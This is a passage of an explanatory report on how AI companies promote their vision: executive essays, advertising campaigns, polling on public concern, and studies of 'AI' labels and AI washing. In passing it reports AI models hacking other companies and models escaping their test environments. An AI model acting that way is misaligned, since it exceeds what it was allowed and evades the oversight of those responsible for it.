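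By Zuckerberg's own figure, a majority of the world's computing power would not be enough to preserve the balance. A system with a hundredfold advantage would outmatch all the others while running on just over 1% of that power. The balance would survive only if the improvement quickly reached everyone else's agents, or if several labs made the same advance together. Zuckerberg hopes for the second. He notes elsewhere that labs copy innovations within months, but a few months might be too long.

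Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, doubts that anyone could control such a system. He told Chan and Ortutay that models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies. He wants governments to pause advanced AI development. Zuckerberg thinks it would be more dangerous for a lab to keep a powerful model to itself.

### The reply from phones and computers

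Zuckerberg's best reply to the worry about unequal access is that computers spread unequally and still helped ordinary people. They once belonged to armies, universities and large companies. Cheap computers and phones then let ordinary people publish to the world, film a police officer or run a shop without premises. Google has vastly more computing power than a teenager with a phone, but that teenager can still do far more than one without a phone. If free AI agents spread in the same way, poor people could gain a great deal even while rich people gained more.

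The comparison has limits. Someone who buys a laptop owns it and can keep using it even if the manufacturer dislikes what they write, but Meta can switch off an agent that runs in its data center, by choice or on a government's orders. A model that people can run on their own machines is much closer to the laptop, so Zuckerberg's promise of open models matters more to his argument than the private mode does. Phones also made a few companies, including Meta, very powerful because those companies control the app stores and the feeds.

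### What a word count can show

PPC Land also counted words in the 6,542-word letter. "Balance of power" appears 23 times, including two uses of "imbalance of power", while "advertising", "Facebook" and "Instagram" never appear. "Will" appears 95 times and "should" 30 times. The only dollar figure is a $50,000 bonus for teachers in a Louisiana parish where Meta is building a data center. The letter doesn't give Meta's capital spending, which was $31.08 billion in the previous quarter.

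A count like this can show what a writer stresses and leaves out, but not why, or whether the argument is sound. Zuckerberg leaves out advertising, the business that pays for the free agents, so readers can't tell how it would affect them. He may have been avoiding an awkward subject, or he may have thought that a letter about philosophy was the wrong place for it. OpenAI, by contrast, says in a document that is also about empowerment that advertising supports the free version of ChatGPT.

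Counting has the same limits in academic work. For *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) collected 424 articles from OpenAI's website and 30 research publications from 2015 to 2025. Words from the "ethics" family appeared in only 16 of the web articles. In 2024, the web articles mentioned ethics 7 times and safety 687 times. The researchers also read the passages, which helped because the article that mentioned ethics most was about a new compliance officer whose previous job title had contained the word. People can also discuss fairness or consent without using the word "ethics", so its rarity is better evidence of OpenAI's vocabulary than of its conduct.

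### How the promise varies between leaders

Zuckerberg's first letter on the subject, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, came out on July 30, 2025, and is about a tenth as long. It also emphasizes personal empowerment but has no theory about the balance of power. Zuckerberg promised help to "grow to become the person you aspire to be" and accused unnamed competitors of wanting to automate all valuable work and leave humanity living "on a dole". He also wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it made open source, which Nolan (2025) took as a sign that Meta might release less. A year later, Zuckerberg was calling open source "a positive and important force". The change suited Meta's interests, since it had struggled to keep up with rivals that keep their best models closed, but it was also a return to what Meta had been saying for years.

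Altman agrees with Zuckerberg that power should be spread out, but in *The Gentle Singularity* he wants to solve alignment first and then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". Zuckerberg treats wide distribution as what keeps people safe. Four months before Zuckerberg's second letter, Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that either a handful of companies or the public would hold power in the future, and that it would be much better if the public did. This makes it harder to accept Zuckerberg's picture of Meta as the exception, at least in its stated aims. Altman also wrote that OpenAI might sometimes have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", meaning that it might restrict users to protect society. Zuckerberg accepts some legal and safety limits too, but he is much more reluctant to restrict what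 individuals can use.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, bases his argument less on personal agents. In "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), he imagined AI defeating most diseases, raising incomes in poor countries and helping liberal democracy to win for good. People would become freer because they would be healthier, richer and better governed. Much of the work would fall to governments. The Decoder notes that government intervention and international cooperation are central to the essay, including a possible basic income if AI makes the usual ways of working obsolete.

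Amodei's next long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, was much darker. Fortune (2026) reports that he thought it "deeply unclear" whether our institutions were mature enough for the power AI would bring. In the essay, he asks readers to picture a "country of geniuses" with 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing in about 2027.

| Text | Who acts | Who benefits | What the writer treats as settled | Date or number |
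|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, "The Intelligence Age" (2024) | Humanity, by building chips and energy supplies | Everyone, if computing is cheap | AI is the next stage of history | Superintelligence possible in "a few thousand days" |
| Amodei, "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024) | Scientists, AI developers and governments | Everyone, especially people who are ill or poor | Humanity was already heading toward democracy, at least as a tendency | 50–100 years of progress in biology within 5–10 years |
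| Altman, *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) | The whole AI industry | Everyone, once alignment is solved | The "takeoff" has started | New insights from AI in 2026, robots in 2027, abundance in the 2030s |
| Meta, 2025 letter | Meta builds, individuals direct | Everyone with a personal superintelligence | Superintelligence is coming, but its use is undecided | This decade is likely to be decisive |
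| Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) | AI companies, governments and society | Uncertain | A dangerous transition | Powerful AI perhaps 1–2 years away, perhaps much later |
| Meta, 2026 letter | Meta and other labs build, individuals direct | Everyone | Superintelligence is coming, but who controls it is undecided | Superintelligence "in the next few years" |

Some of these forecasts are easier to check than others. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'* (Morris, 2024) reports the forecast from "The Intelligence Age", in which Altman said only that superintelligence was possible in that time. If "a few thousand" means 2,000 to 5,000, it would arrive between 2030 and 2038. His forecast of new insights in 2026 was bolder and fared well, since OpenAI was describing models that performed mathematical research by January 2026. Amodei's 50 million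 geniuses are part of a thought experiment, so they can't be checked. He does make a forecast for biology, but checking it would require agreement on how much progress biologists would have made in a century without AI.

The promised benefits are vaguer than the dates. In *Three Observations* (2025), Altman suggested that AI might resemble the transistor, whose gains are "very widely distributed", but he didn't say how to measure whether AI's gains had spread that way.

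All three men write as though superintelligence, or something close to it, is on its way. Parekh's *AI* quotes Amodei calling the transition "both turbulent and inevitable". That view leaves people free to decide how to use the technology, but not whether companies should build it. Aguirre's pause would let people decide that too. Zuckerberg argues against even a month's delay because he fears that foreign labs would get ahead.

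### What researchers have found in these essays

In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) studied 14 texts by seven AI executives and investors, published between 2017 and 2025, including both of the 2024 essays but nothing by Zuckerberg. Pérez-Urbina labeled sentences that showed excessive trust in technology and sentences that challenged it. Each text's score was its number of trust labels per 1,000 words minus its number of challenge labels per 1,000 words, with the most important labels counted twice.

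The scores varied widely. "The Intelligence Age" scored strongly in favor of technology, while Amodei's 2023 remarks on safety policy scored strongly the other way. Five of the seven writers became more favorable over time. Ten of the 14 texts combined a nearly utopian future with the idea that technology is the main or inevitable cause of progress. All but one, a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, acknowledged risks, and those 13 all went on to justify the risk, offer a technical solution or otherwise defend technology.

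The figure of 13 out of 14 is less damning than it sounds, because writers usually describe a problem before its solution, and people who build software tend to propose software. Pérez-Urbina also counts any rebuttal of a concern as support for technology, whether or not the rebuttal is correct.

In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) closely reads two essays, Altman's "The Intelligence Age" and Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace", and finds the same four habits in both. Altman and Amodei distance themselves from hype and then make enormous predictions. Amodei, for example, criticized AI leaders who talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation" before predicting a doubling of the human lifespan. Both men also present AI as the next step in human history, admit risks without letting them affect the conclusion, and make their companies seem essential without describing them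 as businesses.

Barkett's observation is sharp, but it is hard for a writer to escape a method that treats Altman's boldness as a claim to authority and Amodei's modesty as another way of making one. Barkett does offer a fair test, which is whether a writer's caveats narrow the claims that follow. Amodei partly passes. He lists five things that intelligence can't simply overcome, including the speed of the physical world and a lack of data, and they give him reasons to expect decades of progress in a few years rather than instant cures. But he weakens these caveats by then saying he is open to a thousand years of progress in the same period.

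Barkett suggests studying Meta next. Zuckerberg's 2026 letter would only partly fit Barkett's analysis. He presents AI as a continuation of human progress and leaves out how Meta makes its money, but he says outright that people will be better off if Meta's principles lead.

Neither researcher claims to know what these men privately believe. Barkett writes that the gap between Amodei's modesty and his predictions is not evidence of bad faith, and Pérez-Urbina warns that a change in tone may only reflect a different audience. Neither measured whether readers were persuaded. Zuckerberg could have signed his letter whether or not he believed it, and a company's financial interest in an argument doesn't make the argument wrong. Pérez-Urbina recommends comparing what executives write with what their companies build and lobby for. For Meta, that would mean looking at the rules of the auction, which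 models it keeps closed, and what its agents do when the best product for a customer is one nobody has paid Meta to advertise.

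## How is the promise advertised, and does the public believe it?

Most people will never read Zuckerberg's letters, but a great many have seen an AI company's commercials. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic spent about $399 million on US linear television (scheduled broadcast and cable channels, as opposed to streaming) in 2025. They spent another $266 million between January 1 and April 20, 2026. The figures come from the advertising measurement firm iSpot, and Marketing Brew (2026) published them:

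| Company | 2025 | January 1 to April 20, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $190.5 million | $81.7 million |
| Meta | $65.7 million | $64.2 million |
| OpenAI | $65.5 million | $64.9 million |
| Microsoft | $61.1 million | $34.4 million |
| Anthropic | $16.5 million | $21.1 million |
| **Total** | **$399.3 million** | **$266.3 million** |

That works out to about $1.1 million a day in 2025 and $2.4 million a day in early 2026. The 2026 rate is probably too high for the whole year, because the Super Bowl falls in February and a 30-second slot cost around $8 million.

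Later estimates also point upward, but they count different things. The Chinese news site ifeng (October 2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal report, says the monitoring firm MediaRadar put US advertising for AI products at $936 million since 2023, more than half of it in the first eight months of 2026. That leaves less than $468 million for 2023 through 2025, yet MediaRadar had earlier counted more than $473 million in 2025 alone, according to Digiday's *Facing ‘AI slop’ and a trust problem, AI platforms invest* (2026). The earlier count presumably included more companies or products. Another firm, Sensor Tower, estimated that AI brands spent $424 million on US advertising in the first quarter of 2026, more than three times as much as a year earlier. Marketing Brew's *Advertisers have spent $1.3 billion on digital ads touting AI* (2026) reports that figure too. The $1.3 billion in its title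 covers January to May and includes any brand that mentions AI, such as a bank or a fitness app.

### The Super Bowl commercials

According to Axios' *AI, super drugs and smart glasses* (2026), sixteen technology companies bought national spots in the Super Bowl of February 8, 2026. Peter Lazarus, who oversees sports advertising at the broadcaster NBCUniversal, said before the game that each AI commercial would be about "how AI can improve your life".

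A sentimental Google commercial showed a mother and son using Gemini, the company's AI model, to picture their new home, something viewers could try for themselves. OpenAI advertised Codex, its programming tool, with the message that anyone can build things with AI, which is a more ambitious claim than Google's. To test it, someone could give Codex to a few hundred people who have never programmed and count how many produce working software. Meta promoted its AI glasses to athletes.

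Anthropic's advertising mostly promoted the absence of ads in Claude. It made four satirical commercials, titled "Deception", "Betrayal", "Treachery" and "Violation", in which AI assistants interrupt a conversation to sell the user something. Each ended with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." OpenAI had begun testing ads in ChatGPT a few weeks earlier. Goldman (2026) reports in *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash* that Altman called the commercials funny but "clearly dishonest", while Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, insisted that they weren't about OpenAI.

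Altman complained that OpenAI "would obviously never run ads in the way Anthropic depicts them", as quoted in Communicate Online's *Anthropic Rejects Ads in Claude, Takes Aim at ChatGPT*. He had a point. The sketches' closing line was true, but anyone who took them as a preview of ChatGPT would have expected sales pitches inside its advice, which OpenAI had ruled out. Anthropic's underlying worry is still reasonable, and Meta's shopping agent raises the same one. By September 2026, ChatGPT's advertising was bringing in more than $1 billion a year and users were seeing more ads per hour, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT ads pass 1bn run rate as financial services spend triples* (2026). This growth doesn't show that advertisers have influenced ChatGPT's answers.

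Anthropic promised in *Claude is a space to think* that Claude "will remain ad-free", but it reserved the right to change this policy. iphonewalle's *Anthropic Promises Claude Will Remain Ad-Free* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that if it ever needs to revisit the policy, it will "be transparent about our reasons for doing so". OpenAI's Sam Altman said that Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people", although Claude has a free version and its basic subscription costs $20 a month, the same as ChatGPT Plus.

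Altman's better argument was that "access creates agency". A free chatbot with ads may do more for someone who can't afford a subscription than an ad-free one with tighter limits. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* reports that most consumers would accept ads in exchange for free access.

### Optimism and mascots

Meta's one-minute ad of July 23, 2026 shows little of its AI, much as Apple's 1984 commercial never showed the Macintosh at work. Engadget's *Meta's pro-AI ad campaign is conspicuously light on AI* describes a crowd walking, people smiling and a couple dancing, followed by glimpses of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The name of Meta's latest model appears briefly on a laptop, but nobody uses the model. The last 15 seconds feature Meta's smart glasses, again without mentioning AI.

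The narrator in Meta's campaign says that "some people will have you believe AI will make us less connected" and that Meta disagrees, according to Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign*. As evidence, the campaign says Meta has connected 3.5 billion people over 22 years. Mara Einstein, a professor of media studies, objects in Osmonbekov (2026), *‘Call us whatever the hell you want’*, that AI is not the same technology as the social media Meta used to connect people. Even viewers who love Facebook can't infer from it whether an AI agent will bring them closer to their friends.

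Osmonbekov also quotes marketing scholars who think that Meta used nostalgia to draw attention away from recent trouble. A week earlier, employees had sued the company, alleging that it had used AI in laying off 8,000 people and that the cuts disproportionately affected workers on leave. Meta presented the film as its answer to people who fear AI, but the film doesn't address what they fear, such as losing their jobs.

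Anthropic did acknowledge those fears in its advertising that summer, with the message that there is "hope in hard questions". In *The AI Industry Has Acted So Badly*, Wilkins (2026) dismisses this as a publicity stunt. The slogan is more candid than Meta's "The future is for everyone" but equally hard to test, because it doesn't name a question or anything Claude does to help answer one.

In the autumn, the companies began using cute characters to market their AI agents. Meta's billboards and television commercials now feature Jolly, a fuzzy mascot with rosy cheeks for Muse, the agent it launched on September 8. On September 29, OpenAI introduced Dots, agents that users can dress in berets and bow ties. The day before, it had announced that it had shelved its next model over safety concerns (InternetUA, *Милі персонажі від OpenAI, Meta та Anthropic*, 2026). The brand consultant Allen Adamson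 told the Wall Street Journal that it is hard to be afraid of something cute. Anthropic also has a mascot, a pixelated orange crab named Clawd, but uses it only with software developers.

These characters represent products that require a lot of trust. Muse can search for a product, go through the checkout and prepare a purchase for its user to approve. In Sataua (2026), *A Clippy marketing moment with Muse*, the public relations scholar Justin Joseph warns that a friendly face may lead people to conclude that an agent is safe and reliable before they have seen much of its work. A mascot is a clever way to suggest reliability because the company doesn't have to state an error rate that could be proved false. OpenAI says the characters also have practical uses, since different names and faces help people tell several agents apart and animations show when one is working. So far consumers remain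 cautious. Sataua cites a Vogue Business survey in which 72% of respondents would not share their card details and only 31% would leave shopping to an AI agent, even one that knew their taste.

### Advertising to voters

The AI industry also pays for political advertisements. Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Tech Brew's *Fortune favors the lobbyists* describes it as the main vehicle for the $125 million that the industry had raised for the 2026 midterm elections. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million, and the two founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz gave $12.5 million each. The group opposed Alex Bores, a Democratic candidate for Congress who had sponsored an AI safety bill in New York, and supported Chris Gober,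 a Republican in Texas who favors lighter rules. The cryptocurrency industry used the same approach in 2024, when its super PAC and two allied groups spent about $290 million.

An offshoot called Build American AI runs advertisements about issues instead of candidates. It wants the federal government, not the states, to regulate AI. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reports that the group planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising by the spring and that, as a nonprofit, it isn't legally required to name its donors. People who see a Build American AI advertisement about jobs may not realize that AI investors are behind it, whereas viewers of Google's commercial know that Google wants to sell Gemini.

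At the end of August 2026, the group began a campaign for data centers in Ohio, Wisconsin and Kansas, arguing that turning them away "will cost Americans good-paying jobs" (Wilkins, 2026, *Billionaires Pouring Money Into Ads*). Meta had already spent $6 million on television commercials about data center jobs, and Amazon had paid for similar ones in Virginia. These claims are easier to check than those in Meta's film. A town can ask how many people will work at the site after construction, what tax breaks the company gets, and who pays for the extra electricity. Microsoft and Google have said they are willing to cover the increase in utility bills their data centers cause, which would answer one common objection if they put it in a contract.

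### What the public thinks

Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, has tracked American opinion of AI since 2021. It asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In a survey of 3,488 adults on June 22–28, 2026, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% felt both equally. McClain and Park published the results in August in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

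In November 2021, only 37% were more concerned. Pew's question then described AI as computer programs "designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", according to the question list in Pew Research Center (2026). The difference in wording hardly matters, since the current version produced almost the same figure, 38%, in December 2022. By August 2023, the figure had risen to 52%. Most of the change therefore came in the first months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the overall figure has barely moved since.

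While that average held steady, two age groups moved in opposite directions. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of people under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% to 55%, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%. The share of young adults who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years also rose, from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026.

Pew has also asked whether people expect AI to do more harm than good, which is a different question from whether they are concerned about it. In the results Wilkins cites, 40% of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on society and 16% expected a positive one. Fewer, 31%, expected it to be bad for them personally. When Pew asked in February 2026, people could also answer "equally positive and negative" or "not sure", so many of the rest may be undecided.

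Data centers are even less popular. About three-quarters of Americans oppose having one built near their home, according to a Gallup poll that Wilkins reported in July. In August the Annenberg Public Policy Center found 61% opposed, up sharply from March. These polls measure something narrower than opinion of AI, because people can object to a data center's noise and electricity bills while using its services every day.

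*Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that Americans are more worried about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries where Pew asked. In South Korea, only 16% were more concerned than excited in 2025, compared with 50% of Americans. Low concern needn't mean enthusiasm, since people could also say they were equally concerned and excited, but South Korea's result does show that familiarity with advanced technology doesn't inevitably make people fear AI.

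### Did the advertising work?

The rise in public concern doesn't show that the companies' advertising failed. Concern rose most between late 2022 and 2023, before the companies spent most of the hundreds of millions of dollars, and the increase from 50% to 52% over the past year is small enough to be chance. Opinion might also have become worse without the commercials, during a year of layoffs and news about models escaping their test environments.

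Low public approval may be causing the heavy advertising, rather than the other way around. Nicole Greene, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Marketing Brew that AI companies are advertising to build trust because they face "an uphill battle". If companies spend more when the public likes them less, heavy advertising and low approval will appear together even if every commercial improves public opinion.

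The companies also want different things from their advertising. An OpenAI employee complained during the Super Bowl that Anthropic's outlook was negative, but Anthropic's commercials during the game could have won customers for Claude even if they made people more suspicious of AI assistants in general.

There is some evidence that Anthropic's Super Bowl advertising drew users to Claude. Claude's daily users rose by 11% after the game and ChatGPT's by 2.7%, according to figures from the bank BNP Paribas in EMARKETER's *Super Bowl ad boosts Anthropic’s Claude 11%*. Appfigures' *Claude's Super Bowl Bet Paid Off* (2026) found that Claude's app downloads were 211% higher in the week of the Super Bowl than in a week in mid-January, while ChatGPT's were 2% lower and Gemini's 12% lower. Appfigures credits the commercials, and the comparison with rivals rules out a general surge of interest in chatbots.

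The jump may not be due to the commercials alone, because Anthropic had released a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, just before the game, and Altman's angry reply gave the campaign free publicity. OpenAI released a new model the same week without a similar jump, which makes the commercials a more likely explanation but doesn't prove it. The television data company Samba compares what households watch with what they do afterward. Fine (2026), in *Advertising insights for the AI industry*, writes that Anthropic's campaign against a competitor's business model produced the most added interest per showing of any AI campaign that quarter. However, Samba sells this kind of analysis to advertisers, and households that watch a lot of football may differ from those that don't.

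A cleaner test would be to run a commercial in some randomly chosen cities and not in others. Companies already advertise more in some cities than in others. Gemini's share of the ads people saw in Raleigh-Durham, North Carolina, rose from 0.7% to 1.7% in the first half of 2026, but by only 0.2 percentage points in Houston, according to Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are expanding their advertising focus into smaller markets*. But Google presumably picked cities where it expected to do well, so simply comparing cities would overstate the advertising's effect.

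These figures measure interest or use, not whether a commercial changed anyone's mind about AI's effect on society. Use alone can't show that. ChatGPT reached a billion monthly users in May 2026, yet a month later Pew found that only 9% of Americans were more excited than concerned about AI. Researchers could test a commercial's effect by showing Meta's film to half of a random sample and an unrelated commercial to the other half, then asking both groups Pew's questions that day and again a month later.

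## Does the word "AI" help to sell products and shares?

In surveys, people tend to say they are less likely to buy a product if its description mentions AI, but investors have often pushed up a company's shares when it talks about AI. A company may therefore have good reason to advertise AI even if the word puts off some of its customers.

### Shoppers who read "AI" in a description

In the best-known experiments on shoppers, marketing and hospitality researchers Mesut Cicek, Dogan Gursoy and Lu Lu surveyed more than 1,000 American adults, according to Washington State University's *Using the term 'artificial intelligence' in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* (2024). In one experiment, two groups read the same description of a smart television, except that only one group's version included the term "artificial intelligence". That group said it was less likely to buy the television.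 The researchers got the same result for all eight kinds of products and services they tested. The effect was stronger for things people feel anxious about buying, such as expensive electronics, medical devices and financial services. Cicek's explanation is that mentioning AI lowers "emotional trust", which matters more when a failure could cost money or injure someone.

In an interview in Rogelberg (2024), *Why do I need AI in my coffee maker?*, Gursoy described the comparison differently, saying that the descriptions contrasted "AI" with "high tech". If the other group read "high tech", the result could mean that "AI" sells worse than "high tech" but still better than using neither term. Rogelberg also gives the number of participants as about 200, which may be the size of a single experiment.

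Gursoy said that many people ask why they need AI in a coffee maker, a refrigerator or a vacuum cleaner. These products work without AI, so the purpose of adding it isn't obvious. A chatbot is different because the AI is the product, and the term evidently didn't deter ChatGPT's billion monthly users. The experiments are therefore most useful to a company that could describe its product with or without the word "AI". Cicek advises such companies to describe what the product does and "avoid the AI buzzwords".

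### What people say and what they buy

Survey respondents can say they would buy a television without spending any money. They also see little besides a short description, so a single term stands out more than it would in a shop, next to a price and a familiar brand. To learn how a label affects sales, researchers have to vary it where people spend money.

*When AI Disclosure Backfires*, by Choi, Ghose and colleagues, reports an experiment with 152,634 users of a car-selling platform in Asia, run between November 2024 and August 2025. The researchers labeled summaries of customer reviews, not the cars themselves, so the experiment is about trust in AI as a writer, not the appeal of AI in a car. They randomly assigned users to see no summary or one of six kinds. The summaries gave either a car's strengths and weaknesses or only its strengths, and had no label, the label "Human Editor-Generated"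 or the label "AI-Generated". Each group had between 21,000 and 23,000 users.

| Summary | Label | Dealer appointments per 100 pairings of a user and a car | Purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No summary | – | 2.49 | 60 |
| Strengths and weaknesses | None | 2.51 | 70 |
| Strengths and weaknesses | Human | 2.41 | 97 |
| Strengths and weaknesses | AI | 2.97 | 38 |
| Strengths only | None | 2.70 | 85 |
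| Strengths only | Human | 2.70 | 110 |
| Strengths only | AI | 2.47 | 87 |

When a summary included weaknesses, the AI label raised dealer appointments by almost a fifth but cut purchases nearly in half, from 70 to 38. If the researchers had measured only appointments, they would have concluded that the label helped. Few people bought a car, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance in groups of this size.

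Choi and colleagues think shoppers imagine an AI system working through a huge number of reviews, and so believe both its praise and its criticism. The praise persuades them to visit the dealer, but the criticism matters more when they are about to spend around $62,000. Both effects were stronger for cars with more reviews, which supports this explanation. Shoppers may instead have distrusted the AI summary and made an appointment to ask a person, but that would less easily explain why fewer of them went on to buy.

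When the summary listed only strengths, the AI label made almost no difference to purchases (87 against 85). Choi and colleagues say the label increased purchases, but their statistical estimate for this group is too uncertain to support that. The label seems to have hurt sales mainly by making a car's weaknesses more believable, rather than by putting people off AI. Summaries that hid the weaknesses and credited a human editor led to the most purchases.

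### Who finds AI attractive

An average can also hide opposite reactions. In the *Journal of Marketing* in 2025, Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel reported that people who know less about AI are generally more willing to use it, and that most people expect the reverse. The less knowledgeable participants were more likely to see AI as magical, though they didn't have a higher opinion of its abilities or ethics. They were also more likely to feel awe when it did something that seems to require a human mind, such as writing a poem. The pattern did not hold for tasks that don't seem to require a human mind.

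The finding is about willingness to use AI rather than reactions to the word on a box, but it suggests how Cicek's results could be right on average and wrong for a particular company. Suppose "AI" puts off six shoppers in ten and attracts the other four. A survey of all ten might show that the word hurts sales, yet a company that sells mainly to the four would benefit from using it. If those four know the least about AI, they are also the least able to tell whether the company's claim to use it is true.

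### Do customers punish companies that lie about AI?

A company can mislead customers by claiming to use more AI than it does, which is called AI washing, or by hiding its use of AI because some people distrust the technology. *AI-washing* (Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla, 2025) compared the two in an experiment with 401 Americans. Participants imagined choosing a fictitious health insurer that said it did or did not use AI in its services. In the scenario, they fell ill a few months later, the insurer paid less than they expected, and they learned whether it had used AI to calculate their coverage. They then rated the company and how likely they were to renew the policy, both from 1 to 7.

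| What the insurer did | What it had claimed | Attitude toward the insurer | Likelihood of renewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI | That it used AI | 2.49 | 2.04 |
| Used AI | That it did not | 2.12 | 1.95 |
| Did not use AI | That it used AI | 2.44 | 2.22 |
| Did not use AI | That it did not | 3.39 | 3.06 |

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla compared insurers that had made the same claim about using AI. Among those that denied using it, the dishonest insurer scored 1.27 points lower on attitude than the honest one. Attitudes hardly differed between honest and dishonest insurers that claimed to use it. The researchers concluded that consumers punish companies for hiding their use of AI but not for exaggerating it, perhaps because people have come to expect companies to boast.

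A company already knows whether it uses AI, so it can only choose what to claim. An insurer without AI scored 3.39 if it said so and 2.44 if it falsely claimed to use it, so lying lowered its score by almost a full point. An insurer with AI scored 2.49 if it admitted this and 2.12 if it denied it, and participants were about equally unwilling to renew in both cases. An insurer without AI therefore has a good reason to be honest, while an insurer with AI has only a weak one. In the experiment, the customer always found out the truth, and a company that expects nobody to check has less to fear from either lie.

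One lie was also more blatant than the other. The insurer that claimed to use AI "in providing their services" might still have used it to answer the phones, because participants learned only that it had not used AI to calculate their coverage. The insurer that denied using AI had clearly made a false claim. Every participant had also just lost money, which probably made them less forgiving than someone buying a soft drink. In 2023 Coca-Cola said it had co-created a new flavor, Y3000, with AI but didn't explain what the AI had done, and customers who liked the drink may not have cared.

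### Measuring talk against use

Investors can't try out a company's AI at home, so they depend even more on what the company tells them. To find out whether investors reward companies for using AI or only for talking about it, researchers have to measure both. They can measure talk by counting AI-related words in annual reports. Use is harder to measure, so they usually look for signs of investment, such as patents, skilled staff and spending.

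Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, studied about 2,300 companies listed in mainland China from 2018 to mid-2025. They left out financial and information technology firms because they were interested in ordinary companies that adopt the language of AI. They measured talk in two steps:

1. They calculated how prominent 142 AI-related terms were in each company's reports and presentations.
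2. They had an AI model compare the charts with the text and give an exaggeration score from 0 to 1. A detailed diagram of a working system would score near 0, and a stock picture next to grand claims would score near 1.

They then multiplied the prominence of the terms by one plus the exaggeration score. A company with a prominence of 10 and an exaggeration score of 0.5 would get 15. The model's exaggeration scores agreed fairly well with human readers' scores on a sample of 500 documents.

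To measure how much a company used AI, Wen and Guo combined three figures: how many of its patents were for inventions rather than minor improvements or designs, how much it added to its software, data and similar assets, and what share of its pay went to technical research staff. These figures are hard to fake, but they mostly reflect technology in general rather than AI. A furniture maker that hired chemists to develop a better varnish could score well without using any AI, while one that ran its whole warehouse on rented AI software could score badly.

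Wen and Guo counted a company as AI washing if its talk about AI was in the top 30% of its industry that quarter and its investment over the next year was below the industry's median. That was true in 12.4% of cases, but this figure is not an estimate of how many companies mislead investors. The rule compares companies only with one another, so it would flag some even in an industry where everyone was honest. If talk and investment were unrelated, it would flag about 15% of cases (half of 30%).

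*Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026), a second paper by the same researchers, uses more direct evidence and covers 4,892 Chinese companies. Their software breaks a company's reports into single claims and looks for images and video that support or contradict each one. It then checks the claims against patents, job advertisements, research spending and signs of computer purchases. The regulator had confirmed AI-related disclosure violations in 1,247 of the 88,412 company-quarters in the dataset, or about 1.4%. The true rate of misleading claims is probably higher because regulators don't catch every case.

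According to Wen and Guo's first paper, companies that talked more about AI tended to invest more. But when a given company began to talk more about AI, its investment did not predictably rise over the following year. Investors can therefore learn little about what a company will do next from a sudden increase in its talk about AI.

### What happens to the share price

Even so, companies that talked more tended to have higher share returns. Wen and Guo measured each company's return relative to the wider market from three days before its earnings announcement to three days after. A company with a talk score one standard deviation above average, higher than roughly five companies in six, returned about 1.3 percentage points more than an average one.

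Over 180 days, talk by itself no longer made a clear difference, while companies that invested one standard deviation more did more than 4 points better. Among companies that Wen and Guo counted as AI washing, each extra standard deviation of talk went with a return about 7 points lower. (They write elsewhere in the paper that the early gains last three to six months, but their price tables cover only the seven-day and 180-day periods.)

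Wen and Guo interpret the later fall in share prices as investors discovering that the companies' AI claims were empty. That may be right, but their method can't establish it, because they identified AI washing partly from what companies invested in the same months that their shares fell. A machinery maker might praise AI in March, lose its biggest customer in May and cut its research budget to survive. Its shares would fall because it lost the customer, but in the data it would look like a company punished for AI washing. Wen and Guo adjust for profits and growth, among other things, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

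Funds that make frequent trades bought more shares in companies that talked a lot about AI. Long-term investors, such as social security funds, held more shares in companies that invested in AI, and held fewer shares in an AI-washing company the more it talked about AI. If the long-term investors were right, some of their gains came at the expense of people who had bought shares because of a press release.

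Wen and Guo summarize similar evidence from a study of US listed companies by Li (2025). Li found that AI talk raised share prices around earnings announcements, but over the next 180 trading days only real AI activity went with higher returns. In about 10.8% of cases, Li found a large gap between talk and use. That percentage also depends on how big a gap the researcher counts as large. Wen and Guo describe Li's measure of use differently in their two papers, as based on staff in one and on patents and research spending in the other.

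Startups may also benefit from mentioning AI. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla cite an estimate that those that do attract 15–50% more investment than those that don't. But startups that really build AI may need more money and have better prospects, so the word itself may not account for the whole difference.

### Companies that change their names

Allbirds' turn to AI is a more dramatic example than anything in these averages. The shoe company went public in 2021 at a valuation of $4.1 billion, but by 2026 it was selling its footwear business for $39 million. On April 15 it announced that it would become NewBird AI and rent out GPUs, the chips that run AI models. Its shares rose 582% that day, from $2.49 to $16.99, then fell around 30% by noon the next day, according to CBS News' *Allbirds says it's ditching footwear and pivoting to become an AI company*. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the company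 had no experience with data centers.

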